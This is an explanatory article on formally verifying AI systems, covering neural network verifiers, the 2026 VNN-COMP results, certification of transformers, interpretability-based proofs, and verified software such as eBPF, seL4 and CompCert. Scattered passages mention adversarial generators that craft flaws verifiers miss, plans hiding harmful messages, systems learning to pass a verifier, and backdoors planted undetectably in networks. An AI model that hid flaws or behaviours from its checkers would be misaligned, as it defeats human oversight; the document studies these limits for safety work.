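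In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth disputes the principle that checking a solution is generally easier than producing one. He thinks the intuition comes from a class of problems called NP, whose solutions are by definition quick to check. His counterexample is the halting problem. Anyone can write a program that halts, but no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program halts.

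One commenter replied that a customer does not have to judge every borderline case. If someone asks for a tall pile of sand and gets one that is barely tall enough, they can ask for a taller one. Likewise, a customer who wants a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt. Wentworth answered that this strategy is less promising against an adversary, who looks for candidates that seem obviously fine but aren't.

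The commenter then made the same argument as Leike, that even a well-hidden flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. In a contest for malicious code that looks innocent, he found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once they were explained. Wentworth was not persuaded. People would mostly miss the flaws that are hard to recognise, so the apparent absence of such flaws is weak evidence that they don't exist. Another participant objected, much as Dijkstra did about testing, that fixing one reported flaw after another never shows that none are left.

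Much of the disagreement disappears once the generator has to supply evidence. One commenter gave the example of a number that is the product of exactly two primes. Anyone can make one by multiplying two large primes, but checking it from scratch means factoring it, which is very hard. If the two primes come with the number, the checker only has to multiply them and run a quick test that each is prime. Several commenters made the same point about halting. The generator can supply a proof that the program halts, and the customer can reject any proof that is too hard to check.

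An admission rule can require such certificates, as proof-carrying code does. This makes $v$ small and, if the checker is sound, ensures that no system that violates the specification passes. But the generator must then find both a system and its proof. Tegmark and Omohundro note that the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with the permitted length, so such a generator may succeed far less often than one that only has to find a system.

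For some requirements, nobody knows what the certificate would be. One commenter gives the example of a plan that must not contain a hidden harmful message. The plan itself does not prove that the message is absent, and a verifier would first need an exact definition of "hidden" and "harmful".

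## What does it cost to prove something about a trained neural network?

A developer who must supply a certificate with a neural network first has to find one. The programs that search for certificates track what each unit in the network could output for all allowed inputs at once. They now work well for narrow claims about networks of modest size, but they mostly cannot handle language models.

### Bounds and cases

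Take a network with two hidden units that computes the absolute value of a number. Each unit applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. One unit receives $x$, the other receives $-x$, and the network adds the results:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = |x|.$$

Suppose $x$ lies between −1 and 1, and the specification requires an output of at most 1.5. The check that needs the least computation passes ranges through the network. Each unit receives a value between −1 and 1, so each outputs a value between 0 and 1, and the sum lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too loose to prove that the output is at most 1.5, because the calculation doesn't account for the two units never being large at the same time.

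Splitting the inputs at zero recovers the bound of 1. If $x$ is between 0 and 1, the second unit outputs 0 and the first at most 1, so the sum is at most 1. If $x$ is between −1 and 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the second at most 1, so the sum is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the output is at most 1.

A unit is undecided if the verifier has not established whether its input is positive or negative. Once every unit is decided, a ReLU network is a linear function, which is easy to check. But $k$ undecided units can be on or off in up to $2^k$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 units.

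Verifiers avoid most of these cases by using straight lines in place of ranges. Between −1 and 1, the graph of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ never rises above the line $(x+1)/2$, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ never rises above $(1-x)/2$. Adding the two gives

$$f(x) \le \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{1-x}{2} = 1.$$

The $x$ cancels, so the verifier gets the exact limit without splitting anything. Bound propagation means carrying such lines through a network layer by layer.

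Lines are not always enough. Consider

$$g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x-\tfrac12\right),$$

which is 0 for negative $x$, rises to 0.5 at $x=0.5$ and falls back to 0 at $x=1$. The best limit that lines give for the whole range from −1 to 1 is 0.75, so they can't prove "at most 0.6". After a split at zero, both units output 0 on the negative side, and on the positive side the limit drops to 0.5. Two cases are enough, although two undecided units could have required four.

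This combination of methods is called branch and bound. The verifier computes a bound on the output and, if the bound is too loose, splits an undecided unit or a range of inputs in two and tries again on each part. It drops every part that meets the specification and searches for a counterexample at the same time. It stops when no parts are left, when it finds a counterexample or when time runs out.

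### Hard in the worst case

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check by running the network on it. But a method that quickly found a counterexample whenever one exists, for every network, would also quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

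Verification is hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to set variables to true (1) or false (0) so that every clause on a list holds, for example "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". A unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(c-a-b)$ outputs 0 if this clause holds and 1 if it fails. With one such unit per clause, the outputs add up to zero exactly when all the clauses hold. The network's inputs could also be fractions such as 0.5, so each variable also gets a copy of $g$, which between 0 and 1 is zero only at the two ends, and the outputs of these copies are added into a second sum. Some input makes both sums zero if and only if the puzzle has a solution, so anyone who can determine whether such an input exists can also determine whether the puzzle has a solution.

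The theorem is much weaker than the undecidability results for programs. For ReLU networks, there is a procedure that always gives the right answer, and the theorem only makes it likely that this procedure is sometimes impractically slow. It does not show that any particular trained network is hard to verify.

A counterexample is a short proof that a network violates its specification, but a network that meets its specification may have no comparably short proof that it does. If NP and coNP differ, as most complexity theorists believe, then in any fixed proof system some true claims about networks have no short proof. Requiring the developer to supply the proof would not help in those cases.

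Verification has been easier in practice than in the worst case. A standard test has 186 properties to check across 45 small networks, each with 300 units, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that some of the original checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 properties with a limit of 116 seconds each. Four verifiers also solved all 100 logic puzzles, with up to 100 variables each, that the organisers had encoded as networks.

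### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, has compared neural network verifiers since 2020. The organisers run the tools on cloud computers that cost the same. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. The main track in 2026 had 13 tools and 3,373 tasks, with each task consisting of a network, a property and a time limit.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, comes from a team at the University of Illinois and uses bound propagation with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 tasks, or 94%, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It also won the year before, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

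| Network | Parameters | Property | Time limit per task | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | Flight stays stable | 27 seconds on average | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Advice is right for a range of situations | 116 seconds | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Label survives small changes to an image | 100 seconds | 62% |
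| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | Same | 8 minutes | 80% |
| Object recognition, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | Same | 100 seconds | 80% |
| Object recognition, VGG-16 | 138 million | Same | 20 minutes on average | 100% |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The winner settled every task for VGG-16, the largest network, but only 62% of those for transformers about 2,000 times smaller, partly because some of the VGG-16 tasks let only a single pixel change, which leaves few units undecided. The percentages do not show how often verification would succeed on ordinary inputs, because the proposers of the transformer and 100-class tasks had removed the easiest ones.

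Konstantin Kaulen entered a deliberately simple tool that looks for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation once, without splitting the problem into cases. It found 1,007 counterexamples, close to the winner's total, but proved only 544 properties, which shows how much splitting contributes.

Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that the organisers judged incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. Most of these 1,135 answers came from one newcomer, which had a bug in how it reported counterexamples. But the tool in fourth place had 94, and the winner had one, in a set of tasks with deliberately well-hidden counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require a proof whenever a tool claims that a property holds. Without a proof, anyone relying on the result has to trust the entire verifier.

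Many verification algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, while computers round at every step. If an output lies very close to the limit, it may meet the specification in exact arithmetic but violate it on the machine that runs the network. The competition organisers fixed the software version and processor on which they checked counterexamples. An operator who relies on a proof would need a similar restriction or a verifier that accounts for rounding.

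Vibecheck took second place. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Anthropic's Claude Code, a tool in which an AI model writes the software. Vibecheck settled 3,108 tasks with no incorrect answers. Building a competitive verifier evidently takes much less work than it used to, though running one still means working through the cases.

Developers can also train a network so that its bounds stay tight, but this lowers its accuracy. Kaulen trained such networks to sort small photographs into ten classes. One network labelled 83.5% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% of the test images would keep their correct label under changes of up to 2 brightness steps out of 255. For a network trained to withstand 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

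Making the first network wider raised its accuracy to 85.4%, but the share with a proof fell to 60.3%. The share of checks that hit the 1,000-second limit rose from 6.6% to 14.3%. Across six such networks, 2,994 of 60,000 checks hit the limit, and those checks alone used about 35 days of computing.

### From stable labels to safe behaviour

Most of these properties concern robustness, meaning that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. For an image $x_0$ and a limit $\epsilon$ on the change to each colour value, the claim is

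$$\forall x:\ \|x-x_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon \ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{label}(x) = \mathrm{label}(x_0).$$

The vision transformers receive images with 3,072 colour values, and each value may go up or down by one step, or stay the same. That allows up to $3^{3072}$ images, more than $10^{1465}$, which is too many to test individually, though they would all look the same to a person. The proof does not apply to a new photograph of the same scene taken from a metre to the left.

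Such a proof also does not establish whether the label is right or what happens when another system acts on it. Researchers prove robustness so often partly because it is easy to define. They can specify that the answer must stay the same without defining what a pedestrian is or what counts as harm.

One set of tasks comes closer to a safety requirement for chatbots. Its networks classify sentences, for instance to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier then checks whether a small classifier gives the right answer for every list in a box that contains several rewordings of the sentence. α,β-CROWN proved 418 of the 1,080 properties and refuted the other 662. A refutation is hard to interpret because the misclassified list may not correspond to any sentence. The guarantee covers only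 the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the language model that produces the numbers.

The tasks most like the water-tank proof come from control engineering. In one set, a network that includes the control policy and the system's dynamics marks out a region of safe states, and the verifier checks that no step leads out of it. A successful proof establishes an inductive invariant for every state within the stated limits, not just for states near one example. The winner proved six of the 12 tasks and refuted the other six. But these networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and two to six numbers describe the whole state of the system. For an AI agent that uses the internet, nobody has a comparable list of numbers or equations for how they change.

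### Guarantees for transformers

Dolcetti and colleagues write that the competition's networks have up to a few million parameters, while language models can have hundreds of billions. VGG-16 has more than a few million, but a language model with 200 billion parameters would still be over 1,400 times its size.

Language models also have a different architecture, the transformer, whose central operation is attention. For each word, an attention head computes a score for other words in the text and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Each score is a sum of products in which both factors depend on the input. Such products are difficult for bound propagation. If $x$ lies between −1 and 1, then $x \cdot x$ is never negative, but a verifier that bounds the two factors separately can only establish that the product lies between −1 and 1. Huang, Wei and colleagues develop tighter bounds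 for these products in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) represent the products exactly, as polynomials, for as long as they can. They applied their method to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and certified which word an attention head gives the most weight to when the numbers that represent the words shift slightly. They also attacked the model to judge how much the method could still improve. A sound verifier can't certify a case in which an attack succeeds, so the share of cases that withstood attack is an upper limit on the share that can be certified.

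| Model and layer | Size of shift | Certified | Withstood attack | Time per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters), first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 5 seconds |
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters), second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 22 seconds |
| GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 45 minutes |

For the second layer, a model about three times as large took over 100 times as long, even with shifts half the size.

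Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the smaller model's prediction of the next word stays the same. They certified that the top prediction stayed ahead of the 19 next most likely candidates for 45 of 50 texts. They could certify that it stayed ahead of the rest of the vocabulary, which has about 50,000 entries, for 20 texts.

These results are impressive for a model of this size, but they guarantee very little. The shifts they cover are only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other word, so replacing a single word takes the text outside the certificate. Results beyond the first layer also depend on an error estimate that the researchers derive from samples and multiply by a safety factor. Their attacks found no false certificate in 450 trials, but this doesn't prove the method correct. The results also cover the prediction of only one word, whereas a chatbot's answer may have hundreds,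 each of which influences the next.

More hardware will help to some extent. Standard tools have to fit the network's weights and the coefficients of the bounding lines in a single processor's memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, adapt two techniques used to train large models to spread this load over several processors. This removes a limit on size but does not tighten the bounds, and loose bounds force a verifier to split cases. Another response is to give up certainty. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) does this by putting an upper bound on the probability of rare failures.

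### Does understanding a network shorten the proof?

Branch and bound treats the weights as arbitrary numbers. Someone who knew what algorithm the network had learned might skip most of the cases. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 151 tiny transformers that had learned to pick the largest number from a short list. It compared 102 strategies for proving a lower limit on a model's accuracy.

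Brute force runs the model on every possible list. If a list has four numbers and each can take 64 values, there are $64^4$ lists, or about 17 million. Running the model on all of them gives its exact accuracy, but each number added to the list requires 64 times as many runs.

The shorter proofs use the fact that the model attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. The prover can then check the largest number together with the numbers most likely to draw attention away from it, rather than every list. Checking groups of three numbers, for example, means $64^3$ cases, or about 260,000. The accuracy these proofs guarantee is lower, because the prover has to assume the worst about everything left out.

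*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a general approach in which a program $V(\theta, E)$ takes the network's weights $\theta$ and an explanation $E$ of how the network works, and computes a guaranteed lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound holds even if the explanation is wrong, but it will then be low or take long to compute.

Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the model, and that explanations closer to what the model does gave tighter limits. They call the evidence preliminary. Their models had a single layer and lacked several components of a normal transformer. The researchers also could not shorten the part of the proof about copying by much.

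The main obstacle was "structureless errors". An explanation never accounts for every weight exactly, and what remains looks like noise. If there are 10,000 errors of size 0.01, each equally likely to be positive or negative, they mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 1. Unless a proof shows that they cancel, it has to allow for a total of 100. Over many layers, such allowances soon make the guaranteed accuracy worthless.

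In a 2024 follow-up, Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues studied networks that had learned to combine any two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects. Their explanation of how the networks work led to proofs that ran three times as fast as brute force, though brute force also took little compute because there are only 14,400 possible inputs. For 45% of the networks, the proofs guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. For the others, the explanation was incomplete or the errors were too large.

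Verification can also correct an explanation. Earlier researchers had found two attention heads in GPT-2 that seemed to do the same job of spotting a repeated name. When Zhang and colleagues allowed shifts of 0.0005, they could prove that one head kept its attention on the same word in all 60 test sentences, but they could prove this for the other head in only one sentence. Looking at individual sentences would not have revealed this difference.

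### Arguments that fall short of proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is looking for a kind of argument that falls between a test and a proof, called a heuristic argument. It treats quantities as independent until someone points out a connection between them. In the network for $|x|$, each of the two units is active for half of the inputs between −1 and 1, so the initial estimate is that both are active for a quarter of the inputs. Once someone points out that one unit receives the negative of what the other receives, the estimate drops to zero.

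For structureless errors, such an argument gives the typical total of 1 instead of the worst case of 100, which is why Gross and colleagues suggest it as a way forward. But the estimate can be wrong as long as an important connection goes unnoticed, and in a safety argument that connection could be the one that makes the system dangerous.

ARC also needs some reason to believe that good explanations exist. In 2025 it proposed a precise version of the idea that extreme coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. Take a reversible circuit $C$, which turns every string of $3n$ bits into another such string without ever producing the same result twice. Let $P(C)$ be the claim that no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs to consider, and each has about a one in $2^n$ chance of giving such an output, so a random circuit should have about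 $2^n$ exceptions. The chance that it has none is roughly

$$e^{-2^n},$$

which for $n=10$ is about one in $10^{445}$.

The no-coincidence conjecture holds that whenever $P(C)$ is true, there is a reason that a computer can check quickly. More exactly, there is a fast verifier $V$ with two properties:

- If $P(C)$ is true, some reasonably short text $\pi$ makes $V$ accept $C$.
- For at least 99% of random circuits, no text makes $V$ accept.

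In the terms used for verifiers of AI systems, $V$ is complete but need not be sound. Refuting the conjecture would be very hard, because it would also require proving that NP and coNP differ. If they were equal, every true $P(C)$ would have a short proof and the conjecture would follow.

Even if the conjecture is true, it gives limited assurance about trained networks. It concerns one property of circuits, and it requires only that such a verifier exists, without showing how to find the explanations. The 99% applies to random circuits, but a trained network is not random, and a generator that learns to pass $V$ could produce mostly the exceptions. Cryptographic results also show that some behaviours planted in a network cannot be found efficiently by examining it.

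### Turning networks into code

Tegmark and Omohundro propose extracting a network's algorithm and running it as ordinary code, which avoids proofs about the network itself. The code only has to meet the specification and do the job well enough. The extraction need not be trustworthy, and nobody has to prove that the code behaves exactly like the network.

Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues tried this in 2024 with a system called MIPS. They trained small recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time, on 62 simple tasks such as adding binary numbers. MIPS looks for patterns in a network's internal states, converts the network into a machine with a limited number of states, and fits a formula to each step to produce a short Python program. It succeeded on 32 of the tasks, including 13 that the language model GPT-4 could not solve by writing a program directly. All of these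 tasks have short solutions that a programmer could write by hand, so the experiment doesn't show whether compact programs exist for the tasks people use large networks for.

A more modest approach replaces only part of a network. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces selected attention heads with programs in a model the size of GPT-2. It then verifies, on 1,280 specified prompts, a three-connection circuit that closes quotation marks. The paper states that it does not aim to verify whole language models. Since a computer can run all 1,280 prompts, the main gain is a checked account of which parts of the model produce the behavior.

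*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) relates types of transformer to weighted automata, which are simple machines that move between states and attach a number to each move. Verification methods for automata could then apply to transformers. This would help in practice only if the automaton for a useful model is small enough to analyse. A direct translation can need a separate state for every combination of values the model has to remember.

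## Why are some classes of programs easier to verify?

Neural networks are hard to verify partly because training adjusts their weights to improve performance, regardless of whether anyone can prove things about the result. Programmers can instead limit a program's form so that a checker can decide properties of it that no procedure can decide for arbitrary code. A set of programs with such limits is called a restricted class, and widely used software already depends on several of these classes.

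### What the limits achieve

In most programming languages, a loop can run until some condition becomes true, and no method can always tell whether that will happen. If a language has only loops of the form "repeat $n$ times", where $n$ cannot change once the loop has started, and no function may call itself, then every program in the language halts. Computer scientists call a language total if all its programs halt.

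A total language can't express every program that halts. Its programs can be numbered $P_1, P_2, P_3, \ldots$ Consider a program that takes a number $n$, runs $P_n$ on $n$ and adds 1 to the result. It always halts because every $P_n$ does. But it differs from $P_1$ on input 1, from $P_2$ on input 2, and so on, so it isn't in the language. Few practical tasks need such a program.

Knowing that a program halts also doesn't tell us when it will halt. Suppose $n$ starts at 2 and a program runs the loop "repeat $n$ times: double $n$" four times in a row. The first loop turns 2 into 8, the second turns 8 into 2,048, and the third produces a number with 620 digits. The fourth would have to double $n$ that many times. A checker can immediately verify that the program halts, but the program would take far longer than a human lifetime to finish.

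Other properties can remain undecidable even if every program halts. Pérez-Acle shows this with the requirement that a program return 0 for every input. For any machine $M$, take the program

$$q(n) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M \text{ halts within } n \text{ steps} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This program halts on every input because it simulates $M$ for only $n$ steps. It returns 0 on every input exactly when $M$ never halts, so a checker that could correctly decide whether any such program always returns 0 would solve the halting problem.

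Verifying $q$ is difficult here because $q$ has infinitely many possible inputs. If every input has $L$ bits, there are only $2^L$ of them, and a checker can run a halting program on each. A memory limit has a similar effect because it leaves finitely many states to check.

### Extensions to the Linux kernel

Linux lets users load small programs into its kernel, for example to filter network traffic or monitor performance. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024) describes this system, called eBPF. Each program has 11 registers and a stack of fixed size, and a verifier inspects it before it runs. Because the programs are so limited, the kernel can construct the safety argument itself instead of requiring the supplier to attach a proof, as proof-carrying code does.

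The Linux kernel documentation page *eBPF verifier* describes verification in two steps. The verifier first examines the order in which instructions can run, and rejects programs with loops or with instructions that can never run. It then follows every possible path through the program, simulates each instruction and records what kind of value each register holds. If a program adds two memory addresses, for instance, the verifier stops treating the result as an address, so the program can't use it to access memory.

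Programmers got around the ban on loops by having the compiler write out each pass of a loop separately. Since version 5.3 of the kernel, the verifier has accepted loops that it can follow to the end. According to eBPF Docs, it checks each pass in turn, so a loop of 20 instructions with a few branches that runs up to 100 times counts as a few thousand instructions. The verifier explores at most one million instructions in total, according to documentation from the Linux kernel (2019). This limit ensures that the verifier always finishes, but it also means that a harmless 20-instruction loop that runs 100,000 times is rejected.

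It also rejects some short programs that are safe. Suppose a program reads forbidden memory only if $n(n+1)$ is odd. One of two consecutive whole numbers is always even, so the product is too, and the forbidden read never happens. But a verifier that records only ranges and known bits for each register can't establish this, so it has to check the path with the forbidden read and rejects the program.

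The eBPF verifier protects the kernel's memory and ensures that programs finish. It doesn't check whether a program does what its user wants, so a traffic filter that discards every message can pass. The protection also depends on the verifier's own code being correct. eBPF Docs mentions an optimisation step that the verifier skips for users without special privileges, because a bug in that step could let them gain more control over the system.

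### Programs designed for proof

Proving that a whole program does what it should takes far more work. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) report in *seL4* the first such proof for a complete general-purpose operating-system kernel. The kernel, seL4, has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly.

The seL4 team designed the kernel to keep the proof manageable. Interrupts complicate proofs about kernels because other code may run between two steps that depend on each other. seL4 keeps interrupts off most of the time and checks for them at a few chosen points. It runs on a single processor and leaves device drivers and most decisions about memory to programs outside the kernel. The team also avoided some features of C, such as jumps to arbitrary places in the code.

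These limits reduced speed only slightly. Sending a message took 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a similar kernel that used hand-written assembly code. The proof did not yet cover the optimised code that took 224 cycles.

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The most abstract one specifies what each operation may do. For example, when the kernel chooses the next task to run, it may pick any that is ready. The middle description also specifies how each operation works. In this example, tasks with the highest priority go first and take turns. The third description is the C code. Klein and colleagues proved that the C code does only what the middle description allows, and that the middle description does only what the abstract one allows.

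The theorem holds for the seL4 kernel whatever programs run on it, including malicious ones. It implies that the kernel never crashes and that every request to it eventually returns. The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the code that starts the kernel were correct. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, puts the verified part at 7,500 lines of C. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe later work that extended the proof to the compiled code and to the kernel's control over who may access what.

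The proof of the seL4 kernel is 200,000 lines long in the proof assistant Isabelle, or about 23 lines for each line of C. It took about 20 person-years, 9 for tools and libraries and 11 for the proof specific to seL4, while designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Much of the proof work went into proving more than 150 invariants. Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take 6 person-years.

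Verifying the kernel's C code uncovered 144 defects. Earlier use of the kernel, in student projects and in porting it to another processor, had uncovered 16.

Some changes to the kernel took much longer to verify than others. A new operation that combined several existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to prove. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify, because it broke invariants that other parts of the kernel relied on. Retraining a neural network can change every weight at once, so a proof about the old network may be of little use for the new one.

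CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C, has a theorem of a different kind. A compiler translates a program $S$ into processor code $C$, and an error in the translation can undo whatever someone has proved about $S$. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, gives the theorem as

$$\forall S, C,\ \forall B \notin \mathsf{Wrong}:\quad \mathsf{Comp}(S) = \mathsf{OK}(C) \,\wedge\, S \Downarrow B \ \Rightarrow\ C \Downarrow B.$$

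Here $S \Downarrow B$ means that the program $S$ has the behaviour $B$, which includes its inputs, its outputs and whether it stops. $\mathsf{Wrong}$ is the set of behaviours in which a program does something undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. If CompCert translates a program that never does anything undefined, the translation behaves as the original does. A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem, so users still need to test whether CompCert accepts the programs they care about.

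No procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave the same. CompCert's theorem still covers every program it translates, because the compiler builds the compiled code from the source program in 14 steps and Leroy proved that the steps preserve behaviour. For a few optimisations, unproved code transforms the program and a proved checker compares the result with the original. Because that comparison is undecidable in general, the checker has to reject some correct translations.

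CompCert's proof was smaller than seL4's. Leroy (2011) reports in *Verifying a compiler* that it took 50,000 lines of Coq, a proof assistant, and 4 person-years. By 2018, the program and proof had grown to about 100,000 lines and 6 person-years of work, according to Portland State University's *Formal Verification of Compilers*. In the version Leroy first described, the proof did not cover the parts of the compiler that read the source text and produce the final executable file.

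### A list that is good enough

A gatekeeper does not need a correct verdict on every program. Pérez-Acle's fourth theorem describes what it needs instead. Let $P$ be the set of all programs that meet the requirement, and let $O$ be those that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. If $A$ is the set it actually admits, the gatekeeper does its job when

$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P.$$

By the theorem, a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can do this exactly when some decidable set $A$ fits between $O$ and $P$. If the gatekeeper may never reach a verdict on some programs, a confirmable set between them is enough. The proof is short because the procedure for $A$ is the gatekeeper.

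If a gatekeeper has to admit every safe program, $O$ equals $P$ and the earlier impossibility results apply. The theorem helps when the gatekeeper has to admit only some of the safe programs. Pérez-Acle's simplest example is the set of two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. A gatekeeper can recognise these programs by their text, and none of them opens the safe. He counts eBPF as a decidable set of this kind, and proof-carrying code as a confirmable one.

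A method for generating the members of a set does not always provide a way to recognise them. For example, a computer can list all programs that halt by running every program in parallel, but no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever appear on the list.

Simple rules can exclude many good programs. Pérez-Acle measured this on small models that can be classified exactly, so he could count what each rule excluded. The safety rule admitted only models with no instruction to open the safe, and the confidentiality rule admitted only models that never publish anything.

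| Size of model | Safe models admitted | Confidential models admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 states | 71.9% | 35.3% |
| 5 states | 47.3% | 10.9% |

The first rule excludes some safe models because they contain the forbidden instruction, even though they never reach it. An extra state gives a model another place to hold an instruction it will never run. By contrast, banning cycles excluded no model that meets the requirement to eventually answer every request.

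More careful checks can exclude far fewer programs. On the 483,641 short programs that Pérez-Acle ran in full, sound methods that analysed how a program runs certified 98.2% for safety and made no errors. For confidentiality, they certified 42.6% of the programs whose correct classification he could establish.

These percentages overstate the practical loss in one respect, because programmers don't submit random programs and can rewrite a rejected one to fit the rule, as Linux programmers did with loops. If a safe model contains a forbidden instruction that it can never reach, it works just as well with that instruction removed. The loss is serious only when no program in the restricted class can do the job.

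### Building AI from proved parts

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes building AI systems from a finite set of components that provably have a desired property, using a finite set of operations that provably preserve it. Every system built this way has the property. There are infinitely many such systems, and the record of how each one was built serves as its certificate.

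A class of programs is easier to verify when combining programs preserves the property being checked. If two programs always halt, so does a program that runs one after the other. But programs that each stay within a safe limit can exceed it when combined. Suppose a pump adds 5 units to a water tank whenever the level is at most 95. On its own, it never pushes the level above the limit of 100, but two such pumps that both read 95 and act together raise it to 105. Melo and colleagues show how to preserve halting, but they do not offer a set of operations that preserves harmlessness.

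The main example is a neural network that performs a fixed sequence of calculations and therefore always halts. Given a judge function $J(i,o)$ that returns 1 if output $o$ is acceptable for input $i$ and 0 otherwise, a developer can run the network on all $2^L$ possible $L$-bit inputs and apply the judge to every result.

This guarantee can disappear once the network becomes part of an agent. A language model produces text one piece at a time until it produces an end marker. It may never produce one, so developers also set a maximum length. An agent adds an outer loop in which the model acts, observes the result and acts again. This loop may run forever even though each call to the model halts. A judge that evaluates the agent's final output would then never receive one. A judge that checks each output separately would not check their combined effects.

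Melo and colleagues therefore want every system to be certain to reach a final state. The simplest method is a counter that stops the agent after a set number of steps. They also suggest giving the system a utility function with a growing penalty for time,

$$U(t,s) = R(s) - C(t),$$

where $R(s)$ is the reward for reaching state $s$ and $C(t)$ is a cost that eventually exceeds any possible reward. The counter is much the better choice. The penalty makes stopping attractive to a system that maximises $U$, but a trained network may not maximise the function its developers intended. A counter outside the agent's control works whatever the agent pursues.

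They also claim that once halting is decidable, other properties of the system become decidable too. This is not true in general, because Pérez-Acle's program $q$ always halts but the question about its outputs remains undecidable. The claim does hold if there is a fixed limit on the number of steps and on how much the system reads at each step, because the system can then run in only finitely many ways.

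### Decidable but out of reach

A program with finitely many possible inputs can still have far too many to check one by one. A small colour image with 3,072 values of 8 bits each has 24,576 bits, so checking every possible image would take $2^{24{,}576}$ runs, or about $10^{7{,}398}$. An agent that can take up to 50 steps and reads 1,000 characters at each could receive about $10^{120{,}000}$ different sequences of text.

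Melo and colleagues accept that their check is intractable in general. They suggest limiting it to something like $2^{80}$ steps, with perhaps 32 final states that human specialists could examine one by one. But there are $2^{80}$ possible ten-character messages, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need 38 million years. Better methods, such as those used by neural network verifiers, can handle many inputs at once, but how well they work depends on the particular network, and the limit on steps does not make them more effective.

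The judge is the other large assumption. Melo and colleagues do not try to define it, and acknowledge that doing so would be the main difficulty in practice. Amer and colleagues prove that, for a model that can produce any text, an exact judge exists only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. If output length is limited, such an algorithm always exists in principle, since it could check outputs against a finite list of forbidden texts, but people would still have to agree on what belongs on the list.

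### How AI systems compare

General AI systems differ from the verified examples in several ways at once.

| System | Size | Task | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux extension | At most a million instructions explored | One job inside the kernel | Rules about memory access and finishing |
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | A fixed set of operations | Exact description of every operation |
| CompCert | 14 translation steps | Translate C programs | The defined meanings of two languages |
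| General AI agent | Up to hundreds of billions of weights | Whatever users ask | No agreed formal statement |

Size alone does not determine how hard a program is to verify, since the largest network in the 2026 verification competition was among the easiest to verify for the property in question. seL4 and CompCert have designers who know why each part works, and a trained network does not. The seL4 team could write down 150 invariants because its members had built the kernel around them. Nobody chose a language model's weights for reasons that could serve as steps in a proof.

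An open environment makes verification harder mainly when the desired guarantee depends on how that environment responds. Users can run any program they like on seL4, and CompCert accepts an unlimited number of programs, so both already operate in unpredictable environments. Their theorems still hold because they cover only what the kernel or compiler itself does. seL4's theorem, for example, doesn't cover whether the programs running on it are harmless. But people want a guarantee that a general AI agent's actions won't harm anyone, and this depends on how the rest of the world responds.

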